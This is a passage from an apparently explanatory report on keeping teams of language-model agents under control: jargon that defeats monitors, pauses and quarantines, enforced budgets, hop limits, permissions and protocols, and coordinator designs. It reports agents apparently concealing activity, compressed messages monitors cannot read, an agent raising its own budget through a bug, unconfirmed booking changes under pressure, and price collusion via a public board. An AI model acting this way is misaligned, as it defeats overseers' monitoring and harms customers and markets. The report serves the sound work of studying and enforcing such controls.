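Accounts differ on who judged the messages. La Nación and SmarterArticles say people did. The Insider, which examined the full report, says other language models did, and that they were instructed to decide whether a technically trained observer could work out a message's general meaning. The Insider's account is more specific and probably correct. If so, the percentages are model estimates of what people would understand, not results from testing people.

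The differences between models are also uncertain because each world ran only once. A new expression doesn't necessarily make a message hard to understand. Agents in the Mistral world used "ledger remembers who" nearly 5,000 times as a reminder that past actions stay on record, yet few of that world's messages were unclear.

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) overstates the finding. Baronchelli points out that the experiment did not show that agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. SmarterArticles calls the messages compressed English, which a reader can understand after learning a few terms. By late September, Emergence had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check its analysis.

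Emergence has given mixed accounts of whether the agents intend to conceal their communication. The Insider notes that, according to the report, shared jargon alone is not evidence of deliberate concealment. However, Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Satya Nitta as saying there is clear evidence that the agents try to be less transparent than expected. Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) also reports the researchers' claim that agents tried to conceal their activities. Even if they did, this doesn't show that they developed the jargon for that purpose. In iDNES.cz's *AI si vytváří vlastní jazyk. Lidem může ztížit dohled nad jejím chováním*, the linguist Niall Curry suggests the simpler explanation that shorthand may make communication more efficient and save computing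 power.

Unclear messages are a problem for monitoring whatever their cause. If a monitor detects 95% of the harmful messages it understands but can't understand 40% of all messages, it detects only

0.6 × 0.95 = 57%

of the harmful ones, assuming that harmful messages are no more or less likely to be unclear. Exame reports that investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had difficulty reading the compressed messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

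A good log can help an investigator work out what agents' terms mean, because the agents' actions give clues. In the Hugging Face case, according to Baronchelli, words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" came to affect what the agents did. If agents regularly leave a file alone after reading "HOLD", an investigator can infer what the word means even if no message explains it. Rules about actions also still work when the text is unclear, as do statistics about the network.

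Restricting how much agents can communicate can make their messages harder to understand. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes a simulated emergency in which agents had different information and a limited communication budget. When the model was capable enough and the agents could review the previous round, they developed codes that were no longer English. New agents could learn these codes, which had their own grammatical rules. An operator who limits message length to save money should therefore check regularly that people can still understand the messages.

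The operator can test whether people still understand the team's messages by showing them a sample, along with the preceding conversation, and asking what each sender wanted. The operator can then compare their answers with what the recipients did. Including messages from the team's first day would show whether its language has become harder to understand.

### What happens after an alert

The quickest response is to pause the team. The runtime starts no new model or tool calls and holds undelivered messages, although a tool call already in progress may still finish. A pause is easy to reverse, but deadlines still apply and outside data may change during the pause. False alarms can also interrupt many runs unnecessarily. If each run has 100 harmless messages and each message has an independent 1% chance of causing an alarm, about 63% of runs will be paused at least once.

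A pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alert is real, exceeds its cost. Suppose a pause costs $5. If 0.94% of alerts are real, as in the first row of the base-rate table, the pause must prevent about $530 of harm for each real alert. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, about half of the alerts are real, and preventing about $10 of harm for each real alert is enough.

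Quarantine is more selective. The runtime cuts off one agent's messages and stops its peers from reading its files, while the rest of the team continues. The team loses any information that only that agent had, and its peers may wait for replies that never come unless the runtime notifies them that the agent is unavailable. The agent's earlier messages also remain in its peers' contexts, so the operator has to use the log to find which agents read them and may need to restore those agents to an earlier state.

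Xie and colleagues tested both removing a suspect agent from the team and sending it a message to guide it back to its assigned role. The message is milder and lets the team keep the agent's knowledge, but it works only if the agent follows it.

Human review can prevent unnecessary quarantines, but it takes staff time and delays the response. Two minutes per alert is probably too little when the reviewer has to look up a team's private terms in earlier messages. Someone also has to be on duty to read the reports, and nobody was on duty during the DeepMind run.

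## Limits enforced outside the agents

A limit built into the runtime works even when nobody is on duty to read an alert, because the runtime can block a message or tool call before it has any effect. An instruction in a prompt doesn't provide this protection, because the agent may not follow it.

### The same rule in a prompt and in the runtime

Sikaroudi (2026) compared the two in *Concordat*, using a customer-service agent for an airline. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. One version of the agent had this rule in its prompt and could use all its tools at any time. For the other version, a program called Concordat made the tools for changing bookings available only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Language models played the customers and were instructed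 to push back impatiently the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change.

| Agent's model | Runs with an unconfirmed change: prompt only | Enforced | Runs solved: prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 112 | 105 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20 | 22 |

Neither difference in runs solved was statistically significant. In 50 tasks with Claude Haiku and cooperative customers, neither version broke the rule, so a tester who used only cooperative customers would have thought the prompt was enough. Checking the final bookings wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the task required.

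The zeros in the table follow from the design, since Sikaroudi used the same keyword test to unlock the tools and to count violations. A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would pass the test. After any "yes", the agent could make a different change from the one it had described. The runtime guarantees only that the latest message contains a particular word, which is weaker than consent. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

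Enforcement also blocked some useful work. The prompt-only version solved 13 Haiku runs that the enforced version did not, and in 11 of these the enforced version handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Before the GPT-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the agent how to respond to pushback, and the enforced version then handed over fewer customers than the prompt-only version (7 compared with 11). Prompts are therefore still useful alongside an enforced rule, because they can tell the agent what to do when the runtime refuses.

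This test involved one agent and one customer, but runtimes can enforce rules between agents in the same way. Hsu and colleagues found that when a prompt told agents to delegate, their behaviour varied widely with the prompt's wording. Hsu and colleagues' runtime rejects any message outside the permitted connections and logs the rejection.

### Budgets for tokens, messages and time

In late 2025, two of the four agents in a research team got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan (2026) use this case in *Agent Contracts* to argue that every agent needs a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, tools, budget, time limit, success criteria and reasons to stop. All eight of the widely used agent frameworks they examined could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a cost budget or a rule for dividing one between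 agents.

It is hard to enforce an exact token budget because the runtime receives a model call's token count only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the runtime stopped it. If a runtime checks the total only between calls, an agent can exceed its budget by as many tokens as the calls in progress use.

To avoid this, the runtime can reserve tokens before each call, as Hsu and colleagues' runtime does. It estimates the most tokens the call could use and refuses the call if fewer remain. Afterwards it can return any unused tokens. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) found that a cautious estimate reserved 6.2 times what the call actually used on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting the tokens exactly brought the ratio close to 1 but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

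Large reservations block useful work when agents run in parallel. Suppose the runtime reserves five times as many tokens as each call will use, and ten agents each start a call that will use 2,000. Together they reserve 100,000 tokens but use only 20,000. If the whole budget is 100,000 tokens, an eleventh agent has to wait even though the ten calls will leave 80,000 unused.

The guarantee also fails for reasoning models if the provider charges for hidden reasoning text that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends setting the provider's own reasoning limits and treating the runtime's budget as a backup.

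Agents that share a budget can also overspend it by checking the balance at the same time. Suppose 100 tokens remain and two agents check at the same moment. Each sees 100 and spends 80, so the team spends 160. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets and found this kind of race in 11 entries of his catalogue. When he reproduced it, the unprotected version overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions with safeguards never did in 30 runs each. One used a lock to prevent other agents from reading the balance between the check and the deduction. Another used Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program that spends a budget after handing it to another agent.

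Alternatively, the runtime can divide the budget in advance so that the agents' shares never add up to more than the total. Ye and Tan's shares stayed within the total in all 50 research tasks, although the overshoot to 56,000 tokens happened in one of these runs. Bugs in the accounting code can break the limit. An early version of Concordat let an agent increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative amount.

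Ye and Tan also measured how budgets affect the quality of the work. A coder and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems, once with limits and once with no token budget and twice as many rounds allowed.

| | Up to 6 rounds, no token budget | Up to 3 rounds, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token budget probably never stopped a run, because the mean and variance that Ye and Tan report imply that no run with limits used more than about 30,000 tokens. The 90% saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, or from prompts that told the agents how much they had left. The drop of 7 percentage points in problems solved wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real decline.

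The runtime sees each message before delivering it, so it can count messages exactly against a budget. Eight agents with twenty messages each can send at most 160. But if every message is a broadcast to the other seven agents, the total is 160 × 7 = 1,120 deliveries, so it is better to count deliveries. The budget can block an important correction as easily as a trivial message. The runtime can reduce this risk by reserving a few messages for error reports.

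A time limit guarantees only that the runtime starts nothing new after the deadline. It can also cut off good work. On 50 logic puzzles, Ye and Tan's agents solved 70% with a 30-second limit, which 26% of attempts exceeded. With 90 seconds they solved 86%, and 10% ran out of time. (The faster setting also turned off extended reasoning, so the time limit doesn't explain the whole difference.)

### Rate limits and hop limits

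A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given period. This protects shared systems and gives people time to react, but it doesn't limit the total. An agent that can send ten messages a minute can send 14,400 in a day. If the runtime resets the count at the start of each minute, the agent can also send ten messages just before the reset and ten just after. Counting messages over the last sixty seconds instead prevents this. In an emergency, the limit delays warnings as well as the messages that caused the problem.

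A hop limit controls how far a message can travel through a team. The runtime attaches a counter to every message, increases it by one when an agent writes a message in response, and refuses to deliver anything above the limit. Suppose each message may trigger three more, and forwarding stops after four steps. One message then leads to at most

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

others. The runtime has to enforce both numbers. In a team of eight without the limit of three, each message could trigger seven more, and four steps would allow 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800.

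The 120 is a worst case and holds however persuasive the message is. The likely number is usually much smaller. If the first recipient forwards the message to three peers, and each later recipient has a 20% chance of doing the same, the simple spread model gives an average of

3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + 0.65 ≈ 6.5

messages. But that average depends on the 20%, which a tester can only estimate and which a new model or a better-worded message could change.

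The hardest part of enforcing a hop limit is deciding which message triggered which. An agent may read five messages and then write one, and the runtime can't determine which of the five prompted it. If the agent has to name one, it can avoid the limit by presenting its message as new. If the runtime instead uses the highest counter among all the messages the agent has read, the agent can't avoid the limit this way, but once it reads a message at the limit, it can no longer send anything in that conversation. The runtime must also attach counters to shared files, or agents can pass text through them without raising the hop count.

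A hop limit doesn't undo what happens before it takes effect. In Microsoft Research's ring of six agents, a limit of four forwards would have let the attacker's message travel from the first agent to the fifth. It would have stopped the message from circulating but prevented only one of the six leaks of private data. The limit can also block useful information that needs more than four forwards. In a chain of eight agents where each talks only to the next, a message from the first agent would get no further than the sixth.

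### Permissions and ownership

A permission determines which tool calls an agent may make, and with what arguments. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that allows each proposed call, denies it or asks for confirmation. The runtime can deny some operations before it applies the ordinary rules. It also handles task-specific restrictions separately, so a general rule allowing a tool doesn't override them.

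A team of agents can do things that no single agent in it has permission to do. Suppose one agent can read customer files but can't send email, and its peer can send email but can't read the files. The first agent can put a customer's address in a message to the second, which can then email it to an outsider, without either agent making a call it isn't allowed to make.

To prevent this, the runtime has to track information as it passes from one agent to the next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system in which the decision about one agent's action can depend on earlier events in other agents. A rule could block any email to an outsider if the chain of events behind it includes a read of a customer file. However, the runtime can detect only that the second agent received the first one's message, not whether the second agent used it. A strict rule would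 therefore block every outside email the second agent tries to send after reading the message, including harmless ones.

If each file has one owner and the runtime rejects changes by any other agent, two agents can't overwrite each other's work. The rule has to cover shell commands as well as the runtime's file tools, or agents can bypass it, perhaps unintentionally. Hsu and colleagues go further and give each agent except the lead its own working copy of the code. Only the lead's copy counts as the final result.

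The failed invoice runs showed that interfaces need owners too. A tester could put the rounding rule in a small file that only the tax agent may change and the formatting agent must read. The runtime can then guarantee that only one current version exists and that the formatting agent has opened it, but not that the rule is right or that the agent applies it. Single ownership also slows repairs, because an agent that finds a mistake in a peer's file has to ask the owner to fix it, and the owner may already have finished. The runtime therefore needs a way to transfer ownership when an agent stops.

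### Checking before an irreversible step

Databases can often undo a set of changes if one of them fails. Work that involves several outside services usually has no such mechanism, so engineers define a second action that compensates for the first, such as a refund for a payment. A sent email can't be undone or compensated for in this way. Mandl and colleagues conclude that an effect nobody can reverse or compensate for may need a check before it happens.

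In their design, agents can try whatever they like in a working area, but nothing they produce counts until it passes an exit check. Engineers set the conditions for this check before the run and keep them fixed. For the invoice team, the runtime could release each finished invoice only if the total equals the sum of the lines and a person approves it. The approval should apply to one exact version and lapse if an agent changes the invoice. Agents must not be able to grant the approval themselves. In Concordat, a model can request a human decision, but only the designated person or program can make it.

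Such a check guarantees that no invoice goes out unchecked. A wrong invoice can still pass if the conditions don't cover the mistake or the reviewer misses it. The check also delays every correct invoice, so it makes sense to use it only for steps where a mistake would be serious.

Checking an agent's plan before any tool runs can also make the agent more consistent. Mandl and colleagues cite Dhage's experiments on agents doing regulated tasks. Restricting the agents to set states, forcing their choice of tool or checking only their output had mixed effects. When software also checked the form of the agent's plan before the first tool call, most configurations became fully reproducible.

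### A protocol for stating the rounding

Permissions and budgets apply to separate actions, while a protocol also fixes the order of messages and the form each one must take. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, developed a way to check such protocols for any number of participants. Programmers first write a global type, which describes who sends what to whom throughout the conversation. They then project it onto each participant, extracting the part that participant must carry out. A type checker then compares each participant's program with its part.

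A protocol for the invoice team could require the tax agent to state whether its amount is already rounded. Here Tax calculates the tax, Format lays out the invoice and Dispatch sends it. The notation is slightly simpler than in the original.

    Tax → Format:
      rounded(number).    Format → Dispatch: invoice.  end
      unrounded(number).  Format → Tax: number.
                          Format → Dispatch: invoice.  end

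Tax has to choose one of the two labels. After "unrounded", Format rounds the amount and sends the result back, so that the tax records match the invoice. The projection gives each agent these instructions:

| Agent | If Tax chooses "rounded" | If Tax chooses "unrounded" |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Send the amount | Send the amount, then receive the rounded one |
| Format | Receive the amount, then send the invoice | Receive the amount, send the rounded one to Tax, then send the invoice |
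| Dispatch | Receive the invoice | Receive the invoice |

Dispatch never learns which label Tax chose, and it doesn't need to, because its part is the same in both cases.

If every participant conforms, the theory guarantees that no one receives a kind of message it can't handle (communication safety), that participants don't wait for each other forever (progress), and that the messages follow the global description (session fidelity). Format can therefore never receive an amount without a label. The conversation also has at most three messages. For longer protocols, Deniélou and Yoshida's *Buffered Communication Analysis in Distributed Multiparty Sessions* gives a way to calculate the largest number of messages that can be waiting at once.

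In an example from Honda and colleagues, two buyers want to share the cost of a book. The second buyer needs the seller's price and the first buyer's contribution, which can arrive in either order. If both arrive as plain numbers on the same channel, the second buyer can confuse them, so the type checker rejects this version. Using two separate channels solves the problem.

### When a participant doesn't conform

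A type checker can examine an ordinary program before it runs, but it can't show that a language model will always write an allowed message. The runtime has to check each message instead.

Suppose Tax writes, "The tax comes to 18.237, and you can take it from there," without a label. If the runtime delivers this message, Format is in a situation the protocol doesn't describe, and the three guarantees no longer apply. The runtime should therefore reject the message, send Tax an error listing the two permitted forms, and let it try again. The runtime should also limit the number of attempts, since the model may repeat the mistake.

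If Tax never answers, the runtime has no message to reject, so Format keeps waiting for Tax and Dispatch keeps waiting for Format. The guarantee of progress rules out stalls caused by a badly designed conversation, but not those caused by a participant that stops. After a time limit, the runtime has to end the conversation and inform both waiting agents, so the protocol needs a cancellation message. Tax may also reply after the deadline. If each conversation has its own number, the runtime can recognise and discard the late reply.

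The protocol can't prevent false labels, so Tax may still label an amount as rounded when it isn't. Ordinary code can catch some of these errors, for example by rejecting "rounded(18.237)" because it has three decimal places, but it can't determine whether 18.20 is a final amount or an intermediate result that happens to have two. The protocol also doesn't ensure that the agents choose the right convention. In the failed invoice runs, it would have forced a clear statement about rounding, but the next agent could still have handled it incorrectly.

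### Protocols for language-model agents

The common standards for connecting agents cover less than such a protocol. According to *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Google's Agent-to-Agent standard defines the format of messages and a machine-readable card that lists each agent's abilities and the kinds of input it accepts. A correctly formatted message can still omit the rounding unless someone adds that requirement for the task.

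*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies the idea of a global description to teams of language models. Its system, ZipperGen, treats each model call as a step with known input and output types but an unpredictable result. One agent makes each choice in the description, and ZipperGen adds messages that inform the other agents involved.

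One of their examples shows why these extra messages are necessary. A planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer, and a fourth agent collects the results. If the executor finishes first, the fourth agent can't determine whether a review is still coming. The planner's extra message indicates whether it should wait.

Bollig and colleagues proved, and checked with proof software, that a ZipperGen team can complete its run from any point it reaches. The proof assumes that every loop ends and doesn't guarantee that a model call returns. Bollig and colleagues leave time limits to future work, so a runtime that uses ZipperGen has to supply its own.

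Language models also wrote the protocol themselves. Each model had ten attempts at dividing an arithmetic problem among three calculating agents, and could correct a rejected protocol up to seven times per attempt.

| Model that wrote the protocol | Valid at once | Valid after corrections | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
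| GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are older models, and newer ones would probably write valid protocols more often. But even with a better model, a valid protocol can still give a wrong answer. All ten of GPT-4.1's protocols were valid and ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer because they misapplied the task's rule on division by zero.

Concordat uses a simpler kind of protocol, in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states, and each state allows certain actions. Before the agent runs, Concordat checks that every state has a route to an end. It also checks that a modified agent still follows the original's rules. For example, it rejects a faster version of a refund agent that skips the identity check and human approval. Concordat doesn't yet support a single protocol shared by several agents.

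### Why a team can't always reach a decision

Suppose three agents have to agree on whether to send an invoice, and one of them goes silent. It may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a slow tool. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that under certain conditions no protocol can guarantee both that the agents never contradict each other and that they eventually decide. Their assumptions are:

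- Each agent starts with the value 0 or 1, follows a deterministic program, and can't change its decision after making it.
- Agents that decide must all choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes.
- Agents can work at any speed, and messages can take any length of time. The agents have no common clock and can't use time limits, so they can't distinguish a stopped agent from a slow one.
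- Every message to a working agent eventually arrives, exactly once, though perhaps out of order.
- At most one agent stops.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that some combination of starting values leaves the outcome open. If every combination fixed the outcome in advance, changing the agents' values one at a time could turn a combination that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1. At some point, changing a single agent's value would have to switch the outcome. But if that agent stops before it sends anything, the others can't distinguish the combinations before and after the change, so they have to make the same decision in both, which contradicts the switch in outcome.

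The second step shows that unlucky delays can keep the outcome open forever. Suppose a message would settle the outcome as 0 if it arrived now, but as 1 if it arrived just after some other event. If the two events happen at different agents, their order makes no difference to the final state, so it can't determine the outcome. If they happen at the same agent, that agent might stop then, and the others would have to decide without knowing which event came first. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the oldest waiting message can always be delivered at a time that leaves the outcome open. Repeating this produces a run in which every message arrives and no agent ever decides.

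The theorem shows that such a run is possible, but not that it is likely. It also doesn't explain why so many of Berdoz and colleagues' teams failed to agree, since their agents communicated in fixed rounds.

Real systems can avoid the result by dropping one of its assumptions. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways to do this. A system can assume something about how long steps and messages take, or it can use random choices and require only that the agents decide with probability 1. Language models already choose their words at random, but the protocol still has to use the random choices in a way that provably leads to a decision.

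Most runtimes use time limits. When a limit expires, the team still can't tell whether the silent agent has stopped, so someone has to decide in advance what happens next. A team that keeps waiting won't make a contradictory decision, but it may never finish. If it goes ahead after ten minutes, it will finish, but the silent agent may come back having acted on a different assumption. For the invoice, the safest default is probably not to send it. The runtime can record that result as final and refuse any later attempt to send the invoice without a new decision.

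Bollig and colleagues use such a default in a protocol for medical diagnosis. Two models compare their verdicts for a limited number of rounds, and if they still disagree, the result is "unknown". This default lets a team that must always reach a decision produce a result by a deadline, but it does not guarantee that its members will agree on a substantive answer. Meeting the deadline still depends on the runtime continuing to work. If several machines share the job of recording the final result, they face the same agreement problem.

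### Combining enforced and estimated limits

A runtime can enforce limits on what agents do, how much they do and the form of what they send. It can also ensure that a statement is true if a program can check it, such as an invoice total. For most other statements, it can't guarantee that they are true or control how much they influence the agents that read them. A tester can only run the team repeatedly and estimate how often these things go wrong.

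The two kinds of limit work best together. Suppose the runtime allows a team to make one payment of up to $500 per run, and a tester has seen no wrong payment in 299 independent runs. The team can't lose more than $500 per run through payments, whatever the agents write to each other. By the earlier formula for clean runs, the tester can also say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs include a wrong payment, and therefore that the average loss is at most $5 per run.

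If someone then changes the model or adds two agents, the $500 limit still applies as long as the runtime counts payments for the whole team. The 1% and $5 figures no longer apply.

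## Coordinators, closed channels and self-policing compared

An operator who has set limits on payments and messages still has to decide how to organise the team. They can route all communication through a coordinator, close some channels between agents, or leave the channels open and give the agents ways to police each other.

Coordinators, closed channels and self-policing might each make a team more predictable, but in different senses. Repeated runs might end more alike, an error might affect fewer agents, or the worst possible outcome might be less bad. Most experiments measure success and errors instead of comparing repeated runs, so much of the evidence on predictability is indirect.

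### Sending everything through a coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the work among three agents over up to five rounds and combines their results. The three can't message each other.
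- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds, each able to communicate with both of the others, and then settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the work, and the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

All five structures had the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, office work and fixing software bugs. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an earlier version with 180 combinations, so its figures aren't directly comparable. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response.

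| Structure | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. For independent teams, the averages in the table give

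(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18,

so these teams failed about 18% more often than one agent. The same calculation gives 0.98 for decentralised teams and 1.01 for centralised ones, which is practically no difference. (Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, perhaps because they averaged in another way.)

The trace-level factor in the table is the main evidence that a coordinator limits the spread of errors. It measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the traces. Independent teams' factual error rate was only 4.6% higher than a single agent's, so their factor of 17.2 doesn't mean they made 17 times as many mistakes. The definition also fits these teams badly, because agents that never communicate can't have coordination failures, and Kim and colleagues count none for them.

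The gap between 4.4 for centralised teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones is more informative, since both kinds of team communicate. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the coordinator, which checks each agent's output before using it. In the traces, coordination failures such as misread messages or conflicting assignments were also less common in centralised teams (1.8%) than in decentralised ones (3.2%), which fits this explanation. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, the structure closest to Claude Code's.

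But containing errors in this sense didn't lead to more solved tasks. Centralised teams solved slightly fewer than decentralised ones, and trace-level amplification did not by itself predict success in a statistical model of all the results (p = 0.66). That test is weak because Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per structure for every AI model and benchmark, so it can hardly separate amplification from the other differences between the structures.

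The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a single agent solved 35% of tasks, decentralised teams 61% and centralised teams 63%. On a crafting task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent solved 57%, decentralised teams 33% and centralised teams 28%.

The study gives one indirect measure of predictability, the spread in the number of turns. The spread was 8.1 turns around an average of 27.7 for centralised teams, and 7.5 around 26.1 for decentralised ones. If these are standard deviations, both are about 29% of the average, as is the single agent's. A coordinator therefore didn't make the length of a run more predictable. The decentralised teams followed a fixed schedule of debate rounds, which probably made them more regular than peers that can send messages at any time.

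### The coordinator as a single point of failure

Because everything passes through the coordinator, a weak one can spoil the work of good agents. Kim and colleagues tested this on the web-research benchmark by mixing strong and weak models from the same company. Replacing only the coordinator with a weaker model lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 14 for Google's, nearly as much as the 15 and 19 points lost when all three of the other agents were replaced. In decentralised teams, accuracy rose by 6 and 4 points when one of the three agents was replaced.

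If each figure comes from the benchmark's 100 tasks, the drops of 13 and 14 points are just larger than chance could plausibly produce, and the rises could easily be chance. The paper gives two different baselines for Anthropic's models, so the effect for them is unclear.

A coordinator can also fail by running out of resources, as the lead did in one of Hsu and colleagues' traces before its coders started. A peer-to-peer team can survive the loss of one agent, but only if another agent notices and has permission to finish the job.

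The coordinator's tools can matter as much as its place in the network. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, restricting the lead's tools made the division of labour more consistent but lowered the share of tasks solved.

### A coordinator in name only

Calling an agent the coordinator is much easier than building a runtime that sends every message through it. Destefanis and Aste tested whether the name alone is enough. In some of their teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, but the other agents' prompts didn't mention this, and every agent could still message every other.

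If the title had created a hub, messages would have concentrated on a few channels. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels that carried significantly more messages than an even spread would produce. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the shared specification and two among 1,077 on the chained task.

The researchers had expected a coordinator to help most when two agents held contradictory rules, because someone has to decide which rule to follow. Among teams of four that could use files freely, those with a named coordinator succeeded in eight of ten runs. Those without one succeeded in five of ten runs in one collection and seven of ten in the other. The difference across both collections was well within chance, although someone who saw only the first might have concluded that naming a coordinator helped.

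The runs in the sealed environment give a better comparison, because the agents there had no known access to the hidden tests. Across all three rules on file use, teams of eight with contradictory instructions succeeded in 69 of 93 runs (74%) with a named coordinator and 69 of 91 (76%) without one. The 95% interval for the effect of naming a coordinator ranges from about 14 percentage points worse to 11 points better, so these runs rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

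Destefanis and Aste did not test an enforced star, in which the runtime delivers only messages to or from the coordinator, and they leave that test to later work. They wanted to observe the network that agents form when any of them may contact any other, and an enforced star would have fixed the network in advance. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, whose coordinators did control the exchange.

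Anthropic tried a stronger version of the coordinator title. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game, and the agents shared a forum and a code project. One prompt told the agents only to form teams and cooperate, and another told them which kinds of team to form. A third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The three prompts made little difference. The games were poor in every case, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players. Anthropic gives no separate figures for each prompt, so a small effect might have gone unnoticed.

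The choice of model had a much clearer effect. Swarms of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 also merged most of its changes, even though its agents worked on each other's files. An operator who wants fewer conflicts may therefore do better to change the model, or have the runtime enforce file ownership, than to appoint a chief executive in the prompt.

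### Replacing messages with shared files

Another approach is to reduce the number of messages. In part of their study, Destefanis and Aste instructed agents to pass all shared information through files. The channel stayed open, because the agents kept their messaging tools.

Requiring files still had a large effect. In the sealed environment, teams of eight with contradictory rules sent an average of 134 messages per run when they could choose how to communicate, and 26 when they had to use files. Their success rate hardly changed: they succeeded in 49 of 62 runs when they could choose and 48 of 60 when files were required. On the shared specification in the main collection, the rule also reduced the text the models wrote by about 42% in teams of eight. An agent could now put a fact in a single file instead of sending it separately to seven peers.

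On the chained task, the same rule increased the amount of text by about 10% in teams of eight and 17% in teams of four. These agents already passed their work along in files, so the rule added files without replacing many messages. The increase was largest for sixteen agents on the sixteen-step chain, where the average rose from 333,000 to 578,000 tokens per run. Every run succeeded with or without the rule.

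Required files may also make the effects of team growth easier to predict. On the shared specification, when agents could choose their channel, total messages, file reads and file writes grew in proportion to team size raised to a power between 1.70 and 2.11, depending on the collection. With required files, the power was between 1.12 and 1.32. Doubling a team would therefore multiply its traffic by about 2.2 to 2.5 with the rule, compared with 3.2 to 4.3 without it. The results also varied less between collections with the rule, but two collections are too few to show that this is reliable.

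However, sending fewer messages doesn't mean agents influence each other less. DeepMind's forbidden shortcut, for example, spread mainly through a shared library. The main advantage for a monitor is having fewer places to watch, provided the runtime logs every version and every read.

Closing all the channels between agents is more drastic. Kim and colleagues' independent teams exchanged no messages and solved 37.0% of tasks, the lowest share of any structure. But the aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. The teams might have done considerably better with an aggregator that took a vote or checked the answers, so the result doesn't show how well agents can work without messages when something else catches their mistakes.

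### Sellers that matched prices without messages

Agents can sometimes coordinate without a channel meant for messages. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where each paid the same wholesale price, set its own selling price and tried to maximise its own profit. In Bertrand competition, the standard economic model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to undercut each other until prices fall to cost.

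When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading them on a public board.

A simple example shows how a price list can replace an agreement. Suppose two sellers buy at 10 and sell at 14, and 100 customers divide evenly between them. Each seller earns 50 × 4 = 200 per round. If one cuts its price to 13, it gets all the customers and earns 100 × 3 = 300. If the other then matches the new price, both earn only 50 × 3 = 150 in every later round. After *n* rounds, the seller that cut its price has earned

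300 + 150(*n* − 1),

compared with 200*n* if it had left the price alone. The two are equal after three rounds, and from the fourth round on the price cut has cost it money. A seller that expects its rival to match every cut therefore has a reason to keep the price high, and neither has to send a message.

Anthropic describes the agents' behaviour as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price if they competed down to cost. Knowing how far prices stayed above cost would settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't report this for the runs without messages. The experiment does show that the board worked as a channel. An operator couldn't remove the board without removing the market, but could delay the prices shown or show only an average.

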